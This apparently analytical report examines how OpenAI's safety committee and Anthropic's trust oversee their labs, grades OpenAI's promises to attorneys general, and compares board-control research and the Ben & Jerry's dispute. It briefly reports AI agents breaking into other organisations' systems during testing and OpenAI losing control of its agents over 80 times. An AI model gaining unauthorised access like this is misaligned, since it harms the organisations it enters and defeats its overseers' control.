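In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during testing. OpenAI says it learned of this only from the victim, so nobody there could have warned the SSC while it was happening. However, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company resumed testing on 7 July, three days after a related failure. If the committee had heard about the problem on either date, it could have asked for a halt before the break-in.

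In September, Not For Private Gain could not establish that the SSC had played any part in these decisions or knew of the earlier failures. Kolter is entitled to the same information as the company's directors, but this helps only if the directors are informed. By November, OpenAI had admitted to California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A list of those incidents, with the date the SSC learned of each, would settle much of the argument about whether it was informed.

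After the break-in, OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee the company's investigation. Not For Private Gain accepts that this is a proper job for the committee. However, the investigation should also examine what the committee itself knew, and somebody else should oversee that part.

OpenAI then paused some of its training and testing in August. In September it also shelved a planned model release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These decisions count as use of the SSC's powers only if the committee asked for them, or if managers acted because they expected it to ask. OpenAI said it made the August pause because it had found that its new model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. Not For Private Gain credits the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for deciding when a model is safe to release.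 The committee could still have played a role under either explanation. A dated committee request or vote from before each decision would establish that it did.

The framework is a weak point. OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, so it does not mention that the SSC now belongs to a separate nonprofit and can halt a release. It assigns judgements about risks and safeguards to a group inside the company, so an employee who followed it exactly could leave the SSC out. OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework, and the new text should specify which events staff must report to the SSC and how quickly.

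A check before release also cannot prevent harm done in earlier testing, and outsiders do not know whether the SSC's approval right covers tests.

### Who checks the facts for the committee

Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026). They work for the company, not for the Foundation. He included the preparedness team, which handles the framework. *OpenAI Report Card* claims that OpenAI dissolved this team right before the July break-in. If so, the company removed one of the committee's main sources of expertise within about two months of the testimony. When Kolter was asked about two safety teams that OpenAI had disbanded earlier, he said that other teams had taken over some of their research.

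The Foundation has no known oversight staff of its own. Bret Taylor testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain argues that this description ignores what OpenAI promised the attorneys general. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so his words are limited evidence about oversight, but they fit the Foundation's hiring so far.

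The SSC doesn't need its own laboratory. The audit committee of a listed American company also relies on the company's accountants, but it appoints an outside auditor who reports to it directly. OpenAI may have the start of something similar. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, it announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessors would strengthen the SSC if the committee received their findings directly and could choose what they examined. If they report only to managers, it will still depend on the managers' account.

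The committee's members are part-time directors who may have less and less time for each decision. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Paul Christiano, who joined in September, thinks six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade or so once AI systems fully automate AI research. He is very uncertain when this might happen. Even a much smaller acceleration would make it hard for a committee to review a system before the company replaces it.

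Christiano strengthens the committee's threat, though, because he can damage the company's reputation by speaking out or resigning. California's complaint quotes a warning about losing control of AI and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees. The wording matches a sentence in the statement Christiano published when he joined the Foundation's board. The attorneys general are a second source of pressure. Not For Private Gain argued after the restructuring that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the SSC let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons.

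### Twenty promises, graded

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review is the most complete outside check on whether OpenAI has kept its agreements with the attorneys general. The table groups the review's 20 grades and summarizes its evidence.

| Commitment | Grade | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep both headquarters in California | Compliant | OpenAI is still based in San Francisco |
| Foundation controls the company through Class N stock | Compliant | It still holds the stock |
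| Both organisations keep the same, unchanged mission | Compliant | No announced change |
| Company publishes the OpenAI Charter | Compliant | The Charter is on its website |
| SSC can require safety measures | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
| Foundation directors owe their duties to the mission and the public | Presumed compliant | No announced change |
| Foundation holds its charitable assets in California | Presumed compliant | Nothing to the contrary |
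| Foundation approves certain company actions in writing | Presumed compliant | No sign of an unapproved action |
| SSC has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | The committee exists, but the contract is private |
| SSC chair serves only the Foundation and can observe company meetings | Presumed compliant | Kolter holds the post; his access is unconfirmed |
| Leaders meet the attorneys general regularly | Presumed compliant | Nothing public |
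| Foundation gives 21 days' notice of major changes | Presumed compliant | No known event that required notice |
| Dual directors have yearly training | Presumed compliant | Nothing public |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Potentially noncompliant | The rule is in the charter, but the year's incidents cast doubt on it |
| Company gives the Foundation staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No known oversight staff and no chief executive |
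| Most company directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Directors' business ties |
| Reduce risks to teenagers and others | Partially compliant | New protections, but also lawsuits and expert criticism |
| Governance policies and three independent committees | Uncertain | No public confirmation of the committees |
| Second Foundation-only director within a year | To be determined | None yet |
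| Public report on the mission every year | To be determined | None yet |

Eight of the 20 grades rest on presumption, and some of these presumptions are much safer than others. A merger or a change to the company's mission would almost certainly become public, so the lack of one is good evidence that OpenAI has not skipped the required notice. A missed meeting with an attorney general would leave no public trace, so the lack of any report is very weak evidence that none was missed.

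The "compliant" grades are weaker evidence than they look. Anyone can confirm four of the five by looking up an address or reading a document. Only the grade for the SSC's safety powers concerns something a person did, and it depends on one witness's account of his own committee.

The OpenAI Charter shows that a company can publish a promise without ensuring that it will be kept. In this statement of principles, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions" in the restructuring. OpenAI earns its grade by keeping the text online, but it has not explained how it would recognise such a project or who would decide to stop competing. Nor is the promise in the company's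 certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding.

The graders are campaigners who had fought OpenAI's earlier plans, but they made eight presumptions in the company's favour, so their review is hard to dismiss as hostile. Their grade on safety decisions is probably the least well supported. Directors who consider only the mission can still make a terrible mistake, so a security failure does not prove that they weighed profit. Board minutes recording the reasons for a decision would be much better evidence.

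Christiano's appointment has since changed one of the two undecided grades to a pass. The other concerns the annual report, which would have been due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had published none by early September, and no later one seems to have been covered in the news by early December. This is weak evidence that the report is late, since OpenAI could have posted it without press coverage. Anyone checking the report should look for what the SSC was told, what it required and what staff it has. Not For Private Gain asked for all of this, with specific numbers, so that outsiders could compare one year with the next.

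### What the attorneys general have done

When OpenAI's restructuring closed, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that he had secured concessions to ensure that the company would prioritise safety (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, California Department of Justice, 2025). The agreements also require senior executives to be available to meet the states' lawyers at least quarterly, and members of a Foundation committee to be available twice a year.

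In September 2026 Bonta announced a formal investigation of the break-in. By 1 October he had subpoenaed OpenAI about its security incidents and risks more broadly, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, were also asking for information.

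Bonta sued on 16 November, and no court has decided the case yet. He accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and of refusing to give his office details of all the incidents it knew about. In the complaint, he dismisses the company's answers to the subpoenas as "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major lab had identified, and promised to keep working constructively with Bonta's office (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

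California is suing both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, which holds the mission and supervises the company. The complaint's introduction calls them both "OpenAI" and doesn't separate the Foundation's actions from the company's. The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws and did not invoke the restructuring agreement. The case therefore shows that California is willing to go to court over OpenAI's safety, but it does not yet test the promises made in 2025.

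If the allegation of stonewalling is true, it is worrying for the SSC as well, though a company's lawyers may withhold from an investigator what its managers freely tell a supervisor. The lawsuit could help answer the question, because the state can demand the committee's papers and question its members under oath.

### Anthropic's trust and the promise to pause

The LTBT faced its own test in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards models need as they become more capable. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

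Earlier versions of the policy required Anthropic's board to consult the trust before approving changes. The trustees should therefore have heard about the rewrite in advance, though consultation gave them no veto. The rule doesn't show how much they were told, how long they had to respond or what they answered, but the draft they received and their dated reply would.

It was a bad time to ask the trustees. The new policy took effect on 24 February, about five weeks after Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee. Two of the trust's five seats were empty, and none of the three trustees had made a career in AI safety. Chris Liddell, probably the trust's third director, had joined the board eleven days before the policy took effect.

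The trust still had some leverage. If Liddell held one of the trust's seats, the trust had elected three of the six directors in office. Those three could have prevented a majority for the rewrite, unless the chief executive could already break ties, as the charter of September 2026 allows. Even then, they could have forced an open disagreement. How each of them voted, and what information they had, would show more about the trust than its formal right to be consulted does.

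The trustees may have agreed with the change. A trustee could conclude in good faith that a pause would let a less careful rival take the lead. Critics can fairly reply that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, because the temptation to continue is strongest then.

On the four needs, the trust looks weaker than the SSC in some ways and stronger in others. Its right to request information helps only if the trustees know what to ask for, whereas the SSC's chair should receive the directors' information without asking. The trust has some kind of team, which Richard Fontaine mentioned talking to before he became a trustee, but its size is unclear. Most of the trustees have had demanding jobs elsewhere. Their threat to replace directors would be slow to carry out, but they would not have to oppose colleagues on their own board.

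Most of what outsiders can see the trust and its directors doing is making appointments. Anthropic's nearest equivalent to the SSC is the board's safety and risk committee, but its members, Vas Narasimhan and Liddell, must balance the mission against stockholders' interests even on safety. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, so outsiders should ask when this committee and the trustees learned of it.

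Anthropic has no known counterpart to Kolter's testimony, partly because OpenAI's directors have had to answer questions under oath and Anthropic's trustees, as far as is known, have not. The public record therefore contains more about both the successes and failures of OpenAI's oversight. This could change, because the Federal Trade Commission served both companies with demands for safety documents in October 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

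### How to read silence

If a body has never vetoed anything, it may have agreed with every decision, or managers may have dropped the plans they expected it to reject. In the second case, the veto worked without being used. The body may also not have known about the decisions it would have opposed, or may have known but thought itself too weak to resist.

If a body has never objected, how much that means depends partly on how many decisions it has reviewed. Suppose a competent committee would object to one model in ten. It would have a 59% chance (0.9<sup>5</sup>) of reviewing five models without objecting, so its silence would mean almost nothing. For 30 models, the chance would be about 4% (0.9<sup>30</sup>), and its silence would be hard to explain by luck. The one-in-ten rate is invented, and real reviews are not independent, because managers learn what a committee will accept. Even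 so, the number of objections is hard to interpret without the number of reviews.

Different records would support each explanation:

- **Agreement:** minutes from before the decision, showing that the body had the relevant facts and why it approved.
- **Deterrence:** an earlier plan that managers changed or withdrew, with a message that gives the body's likely objection as the reason.
- **Ignorance:** an incident log in which the body's first notice comes after the decision, or never.
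- **Weakness:** an objection or a request for information that managers ignored, with no further step by the body.

One log would be enough for most purposes. For each important decision, it would record when staff found the problem, when the oversight body heard of it and responded, and when the company acted. Without revealing anything about their models, OpenAI and Anthropic could use the log to publish how many decisions the SSC or the trust reviewed each year, how many it changed or delayed, and how many days' notice it typically had. California's attorney general could also ask OpenAI for the full log at one of the regular meetings the company has already agreed to.

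## Test whether board and control indicators predict conduct

Board seats and control rights are worth tracking only if they are connected to what organisations do. That connection involves three claims, and each needs its own evidence: that investors gain control as a company raises money, that organisations decide differently when different people control them, and that a change of control predicts the loss of a mission. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary companies, because AI labs with a mission holder are too few and too new for statistical analysis.

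### How investors gain seats as funding grows

The best figures on start-up boards come from Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*. They followed 7,780 venture-backed American start-ups from 2002 to 2017. They took directors' names from notices companies file with the SEC when they raise private money, added data from a commercial database, and classified the remaining directors by hand as executives, investors or independents. They counted investors as controlling a board if they held more than half the seats, or exactly half while executives held fewer.

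Founders and other executives controlled 47% of boards at the first financing. By the fourth, investors controlled 62%. In between, neither side had a majority on many boards, and independent directors could usually break ties. The median board after the second round had two executives, two investors and one independent director.

By this standard, both labs have given investors unusually few seats. Anthropic has raised money far more than four times, yet its preferred stockholders elected only one of seven directors before the listing. OpenAI's investors elect none. Bargaining power probably explains part of the difference, because founders whom investors compete to fund can refuse terms that others have to accept. Ewens and Malenko found that the share of companies under investor control after the second round fell from 60% for those first funded in 2003 to about 25% for those first funded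 in 2013, as more money became available to start-ups.

The shift towards investor control remained when the researchers adjusted for the founders' stake, which suggests that investors don't gain seats simply because they own more of the company after each round. However, fewer companies had the data for that test. The researchers also used a change in technology as a natural experiment. In 2006 Amazon began to rent out computing power over the internet, so many start-ups no longer had to buy their own servers. Investor control became less likely in the industries that benefited most, compared with the others. This is good evidence that a company's need for money affects who controls it. AI labs need far more money than the start-ups in the sample, so the pressure on them should be stronger.

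The sample ends in 2017, underrepresents California and leaves out companies that did not file the notices. It also has no category for a mission holder, so a director elected by Anthropic's trust would count as independent, like any other outsider. A count of seats would also miss the founders' Class F share.

Independent directors may affect decisions even if they never cast the deciding vote. *Independent Directors and Shared Board Control in Venture Finance* (Broughman, 2013) used a bargaining model to show how. If founders and investors know that an impartial director will choose between their proposals, each side has a reason to moderate its own. Broughman wrote that most venture-backed companies share control this way, but his descriptive figures covered only 54 start-ups, and in the much larger sample about a third did. The model also depends on an impartial tie-breaker, whereas Anthropic's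 charter of September 2026 gave the tie-breaking vote to the chief executive.

### Whether different directors decide differently

Studies of listed companies give little reason to expect that independent directors improve performance in general. In *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, Bhagat and Black (2002) examined 934 large American companies over about a decade and found that those with more independent boards did not perform better. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, so a simple comparison can make it look as if the directors caused problems that began before they joined.

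The evidence is better for particular decisions. In a study of several hundred American companies, Weisbach (1988) found that boards dominated by outsiders were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results. For start-ups, Ewens and Malenko cite research by Kaplan and Strömberg in which investor control of the board predicted interventions such as replacing the chief executive. They also cite a study of sales of companies by Broughman and Fried, which found that when investors lacked control of the board, ordinary stockholders were more likely to receive some money before the investors had received everything their contracts promised.

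In each of these decisions, the parties plainly want different things and the board has to choose. For an AI lab, the nearest equivalents are dismissing the chief executive, selling the company or delaying a valuable model. Looking for an effect on average behaviour makes less sense, because the interests of a mission holder and investors mostly coincide there.

None of these studies assigned directors at random, and a board that expects conflict may choose its members accordingly. Ewens and Malenko found that an independent director was 19% more likely to hold the tie-breaking role when a start-up's first funding round included an investor with a record of replacing chief executives. Some of the board's apparent effect therefore comes from the conflict that shaped it.

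Companies owned by foundations resemble OpenAI more closely. They are common in Denmark, where foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen measured how separate the leaders of Danish foundations were from the managers of the companies they owned, for example whether they had separate boards. Companies with more separation tended to be more profitable, which counts against OpenAI's defence of its overlapping boards. But because the study measured profit, it could not show that separation also protects a charitable purpose. Well-run foundations may also be more likely to set up separate boards, which could explain the link with profit.

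In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's foundation, which held about 77% of the company's votes, wanted to replace more of the board than the directors did. Seven directors left, including the chair, and the foundation's chair became the company's chair the following month. The foundation had the power to change the board, but it used that power because the company was losing ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, so strong control by a foundation does not imply caution.

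Public benefit corporations (PBCs) have existed in Delaware only since 2013, and few have gone public, so most of the evidence on them comes from individual cases. The best-known warning comes from Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods that never became a PBC. It went public in 2015 with a certificate of social responsibility from the nonprofit B Lab. Two years later, under pressure from activist investors, its board replaced the chief executive and the company cut jobs. Etsy then let the certificate lapse, because B Lab would have required it to become a PBC. The activist investors never held a majority of the board, so counting their seats would not have predicted the outcome.

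A 2026 court ruling concerns MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation (PBC) that transferred control to its lenders. MPower borrowed roughly $28 million from investment funds, according to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026). The funds gained the right to appoint most of the board and to convert the debt into shares, which would cut the other stockholders' ownership from 74.5% to 15%. Some stockholders sued. In the first ruling on the question, the judge held that a PBC's directors, unlike other Delaware directors, need not seek the best price when control changes hands, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026). The ruling removes one objection stockholders could raise when a board gives up control for too low a price, but it does not show whether MPower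 treated its borrowers differently afterwards.

### Ben & Jerry's: what its board could do

Ben & Jerry's is a useful natural test because the ice cream brand kept the same stated mission while control of it changed on known dates. Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000 under a merger agreement that gave an independent board "primary responsibility" for the brand's social mission and integrity. The former directors later went to court, and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief for their side, quotes the main terms. The board could block the chief executive's decisions on new products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark. Independent directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only if a majority of them asked in writing.

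On paper, this board had a veto that Anthropic's trust lacks, and firmer protection against removal than OpenAI Group's directors have. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said the board would last forever: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." But Unilever kept control of the company's finances and could replace the chief executive after consulting the board in good faith.

The former directors credit the board with saving a factory in Vermont, resisting cheaper ingredients and keeping genetically modified ones out. This is one side's account, but in it the board used its powers for about two decades. Most of those disputes were about costs and ingredients, while the conflict that followed was about politics and risked embarrassing the owner far more.

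### What happened when the board used its powers

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Unilever then sold the rights to the brand in that area to its Israeli licensee without the consent of Ben & Jerry's board. On 1 July 2022 the board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees voting against, according to Fortune (2022). Unilever said that it had the right to make the deal and that the deal had closed.

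This is a rare published vote, and the directors split exactly by who had appointed them. If two of the seven directors had been chosen at random to vote against, they would have been Unilever's two appointees one time in 21. But voting on whether to sue Unilever gave its appointees the most extreme conflict of interest they could face, so the vote is weak evidence of how they would have voted on ordinary business.

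The parties settled in December 2022. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to make several payments, including $2 million a year for at least ten years to a group that buys from Palestinian farmers. The sale of the rights stood, so the board failed to stop the decision it objected to, even though its contract gave it authority over the trademark.

The former directors say the next confrontation began in December 2023, when the board and the company's managers proposed a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. By their account, Unilever threatened to dismantle the board, then blocked three more statements within six months. They also say Unilever barred a post in January 2025 because it mentioned Donald Trump, and pushed out the chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with the board. Unilever denied censoring the brand and said Stever had resigned voluntarily, according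 to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

At the time, Unilever was preparing to separate its ice cream brands and list them on the stock market as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief, a Unilever executive warned Stever in February 2025 that the board's behaviour would make the listing harder. If the quotation is accurate, it is direct evidence that a coming listing increased the pressure on a mission holder.

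### How the owners and the court responded

Magnum became a separate company on 6 December 2025. Within ten days it adopted new eligibility rules for Ben & Jerry's board, including a nine-year limit that counted past service. The limit forced out three directors, among them the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined in 2008. By late January six of the eight directors had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

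No majority of independent directors had asked for these removals. The former directors argue that Magnum relabelled removal as disqualification. Magnum replied that the changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement and standard corporate governance" (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). Nine-year limits are common for independent directors in Europe, but Unilever had owned the brand for 25 years without imposing one, and the former directors say that most of those removed had served less than nine years.

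Magnum has also accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) reported that she had sued Unilever for defamation in March. If the accusations are true, they could explain her removal without reference to the mission, but they would not explain why five other directors left.

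The company's charitable foundation joined the lawsuit in March 2026, saying that Magnum had stopped funding it. In July, the foundation said that its operations were at risk, while Magnum maintained that it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

On 21 August a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed most of the lawsuit, ruling that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on the company's behalf (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). He acknowledged a tension between the authority the merger agreement gave the board and the limits it placed on the directors' power to sue. The ruling did not decide whether Unilever had censored the brand. Castel let the former directors continue to challenge the new eligibility rules and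 some missed payments, so they could still win their case over how Magnum removed them.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. The new directors have backgrounds in civil rights, economic equity and free speech, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). Co-founder Ben Cohen said that the company had added them improperly. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reported a spokesperson's statement that the appointments gave the company the governance the merger agreement required. An analyst who looked only at the new directors' backgrounds would find no drift, because the important change was in who chose them.

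In October Cohen and his co-founder Jerry Greenfield were exploring a plan to separate Ben & Jerry's and give its employees shares. Magnum said the brand was not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand*.

### Did the brand change?

At Ben & Jerry's, the brand's conduct apparently changed before the control rights did. The merger agreement's protections stayed the same from 2000 until December 2025, but the former directors say that the owner began blocking statements two years earlier. An outsider who tracked only the rights would have had no early warning. The 2022 trademark sale was a better warning, because the owner had overridden the board on the most valuable decision then in dispute.

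The change of control did not end the activism either. Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a spokesperson listed the brand's recent stands on immigration enforcement, refugees and voting rights, including a post criticising the Trump administration. If that account and the former directors' are both accurate, the brand criticised Trump more freely after the directors had gone than in January 2025. Magnum may have had a reason to allow this, since Cohen was publicly accusing it of destroying the brand. The list did not mention Gaza, the subject that had caused the worst conflict.

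Most likely, the owner gained the final say and limited the activism it found most damaging, while most of the rest continued. A fuller test would have people who don't know the dates sort the brand's posts by topic, then compare the two years before December 2025 with the two years after. It should also count drafts the owner rejected, because a veto stops posts before they are published.

### What carries over to AI labs

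The methods of getting round the Ben & Jerry's board are more applicable to the labs than the outcome is. Ben & Jerry's is a wholly owned subsidiary, so its owner could rewrite its bylaws and cut off its funding. Neither lab has a parent company, and both mission holders have powers written into a class of stock as well as contractual promises. The table shows how four weaknesses of the Ben & Jerry's board apply to the labs.

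| Weakness at Ben & Jerry's | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent directors could not sue for the company | California and Delaware can go to court over the 2025 agreements | The trust holds stock, which gives it access to Delaware's courts |
| The owner changed the rules on who could serve | The Foundation can veto bylaw changes that harm it disproportionately | Depends on how well the new charter protects the trust's directors |
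| The owner controlled the money | The Foundation owns a fortune in shares but relies on the company's staff | The trust has no economic stake and relies on the company for resources |
| The owner could replace a chief executive who sided with the board | The Foundation's appointees can replace the chief executive | The board can, but the trust cannot do so directly |

Access to the courts is the clearest improvement. Under section 225 of the Delaware Code, any stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to rule on whether the election or removal of a director was valid, so the trust could challenge the disqualification of one of its directors in its own name. Eligibility rules need more attention than they usually get, because Delaware law lets a company's charter or bylaws set qualifications for directors. A new term limit or code of conduct could remove a trust-elected director without any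 change to the Class T share.

The outcome is much harder to observe at an AI lab than at Ben & Jerry's, whose directors could produce a draft, a date and a refusal. If nothing goes wrong, outsiders may never learn that a lab took a safety risk.

There are too few labs to test a forecast. Suppose an analyst used control rights to predict whether each of three labs would keep its mission, and was right every time. Someone tossing a coin would do as well one time in eight. The labs' current governance structures are also too new for a slow effect to have appeared.

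### Grading the three claims

**The evidence that control changes follow funding is strong for start-ups and moderate for AI labs.** The start-up sample is large, the pattern remains after adjusting for ownership, and the cloud computing test supports a causal link. At the labs, the need for money clearly led to changes, but investors did not gain the usual seats, and at Anthropic's listing the founders gained the votes. Heavy fundraising is therefore a good reason to expect control rights to change, but it does not reliably predict who will benefit.

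The claim that control changes alter decisions has moderate support. The evidence is strongest for decisions where the parties' interests conflict, such as dismissing a chief executive or dividing the proceeds of a sale. The vote at Ben & Jerry's in 2022 and the foundation's intervention at Novo Nordisk both fit this pattern. The support is only moderate because boards often change in response to a conflict that would have affected decisions anyway.

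**The claim that control changes forecast loss of mission has weak support.** The large studies measured profits, seats and dismissals, not whether companies stayed faithful to a public purpose. In the closest case, Ben & Jerry's, the owner apparently began to restrict the mission before formal control changed, then allowed much of the activism to continue afterwards. Etsy gave up a commitment without any investor winning control of its board. These cases suggest that an analyst who relied on control changes would miss some losses of mission and predict others that did not happen. Nobody has data on enough companies to estimate how often either error would occur.

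## Combine the readings into a judgement

A judgement about drift has to combine legal rights, a list of directors and the few known occasions when somebody used a power. Two people who do this informally can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts and never find out why. If they follow a written procedure, they may still disagree, but they can identify the entry they disagree on.

### A procedure for two people

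1. Choose the dates before looking at the outcome, and use the same dates for every lab.
2. For each date, name who can elect directors, remove them, veto decisions and amend the rules, and cite the best document for each answer.
3. Count the directors and the empty seats. Note how many directors the mission holder chose, how many work at the lab, and how many are investor-aligned or have other business ties.
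4. Write down each known occasion since the previous date when the mission holder used a power.
5. Mark every entry that changed for direction, reversibility and evidence.
6. Ask a second person to repeat steps 2 to 5 without seeing the first set of marks, then check whether any disagreement would change the conclusion.

The direction mark records whether the mission holder, investors, founders or managers gained power. It describes the change without grading it. If a power passes to the company's own board, the mark should include who elects that board.

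Naming whoever would have to agree to undo a change is enough to judge its reversibility. An empty trust seat and a founders' share can both weaken Anthropic's trust, but the trust can fill the seat on its own, while only the founders can give up the share. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed the similar question of what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

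Each entry has one of three evidence levels. It is "proved" if the binding text is public, and "stated" if it depends on the lab's own account, a prospectus or sworn testimony. It is "inferred" if it depends on press reports, a commentator's interpretation or a deduction.

### Both labs on the same three dates

The table shows both labs on the eve of OpenAI's board crisis, on the day OpenAI's new structure took effect, and in early December 2026, the most recent date. Using the same dates for both stops a coder from picking dates that make either lab look better. But the table leaves out the 38 days in spring 2026 when trust-elected directors were a majority of Anthropic's board, so it needs a full log of changes beside it.

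The last column shows who gained, who would have to agree to undo the change, and the level of evidence. The "use" rows cover the period up to each date.

| | 16 November 2023 | 28 October 2025 | 2 December 2026 | Marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: elect | Nonprofit's board, which runs the business | Foundation appoints all company directors | Same | No change of holder; proved |
| OpenAI: remove | Nonprofit's board | Foundation; also stockholders, by two-thirds and within a yearly limit | Same | Investors; stockholders; proved |
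| OpenAI: veto | Nonprofit can stop any decision | Foundation can stop safety decisions and listed corporate changes | Same | The board the Foundation appoints; stockholders; proved |
| OpenAI: amend | Part of the nonprofit's general control | Foundation can block listed changes; stockholders vote on amendments | Same | Investors, in part; stockholders; proved |
| OpenAI: nonprofit's board | 6 directors: 3 employees, 1 with business ties | 9: 1 employee, 3 with ties | 11: 1 employee, 5 with ties | People with business ties; Foundation alone; stated |
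| OpenAI: use | None known | Dismissed the chief executive, who returned within five days | Two undated requests to delay models | Unclear; stated |
| Anthropic: elect | Trust elects 1 of 5 | Trust elects 3 of 5 | Trust elects 4 of 7; founders' share decides the rest | Trust, then founders; whoever gained; partly inferred |
| Anthropic: remove | Trust, for its own seat | Trust, for its own seats | Trust for its four; founders for the rest | Trust, then founders; whoever gained; partly inferred |
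| Anthropic: veto | Trust has notice only | Same | Trust the same; founders can block mergers | Founders; founders; stated |
| Anthropic: amend | Stockholders can overrule the trust by supermajority | Same | Founders and employees can probably overrule it | Disputed; inferred |
| Anthropic: board | 4 directors: 0 chosen by the trust, 2 founders | 5: 2 chosen by the trust, 2 founders | 6 at the last firm count: 3 chosen by the trust, 2 founders | Trust; trust alone; partly inferred |
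| Anthropic: use | None known | Elected two directors | Elected two more | Appointments only; partly inferred |

All the changes in OpenAI's control rights took effect on one day. Not For Private Gain found no amendment to the company's charter between the restructuring and September 2026, which supports the word "same" in the fourth column. Anthropic's rights changed in several steps, first in the trust's favour and then in the founders'.

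The schedule for the trust's board seats has a better source than the press article that dated the trust's right to elect a majority to November 2024. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites Anthropic's charter of 20 May 2024. Under that charter, the trust would elect three of five directors from 24 May 2027 or eight months after the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The chapter estimates that Anthropic passed $6 billion in the first half of 2024, so the right would have taken effect by the end of February 2025. The entry for October 2025 is the same whichever date is correct.

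### Why the marks should not become a score

Suppose a coder gives a mission holder a point for each of the four powers on which it gained over the whole period and subtracts a point for each on which it lost. OpenAI's nonprofit lost on removal, vetoes and amendments, so it scores −3. Anthropic's trust gained on election and removal, so it scores +2.

The coder could instead score the powers each body held on 2 December 2026, giving two points for a power it held alone, one for a power it shared and none for a power it lacked. The OpenAI Foundation would then get 5 out of 8 and Anthropic's trust would get 2. This sum puts OpenAI well ahead, although the other sum from the same table favors Anthropic by a wide margin.

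Adding up points also treats the powers as independent. Whoever can amend the rules can take away the power to elect. If the founders and employees can easily cancel the trust's four seats, those seats give it little control, but the trust would still keep its points for election and removal. A committee can also earn full points for a veto even if it never hears about decisions in time to block them.

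The judgement is more reliable if it describes each power in a short sentence, starting with the power to amend because the others depend on it. For OpenAI in December 2026, the first sentence would be that nobody can change the company's mission without the Foundation's consent. For Anthropic, it would be that the founders and employees can probably overrule the trust, though the terms still need checking against the charter.

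### An entry that divides reasonable coders

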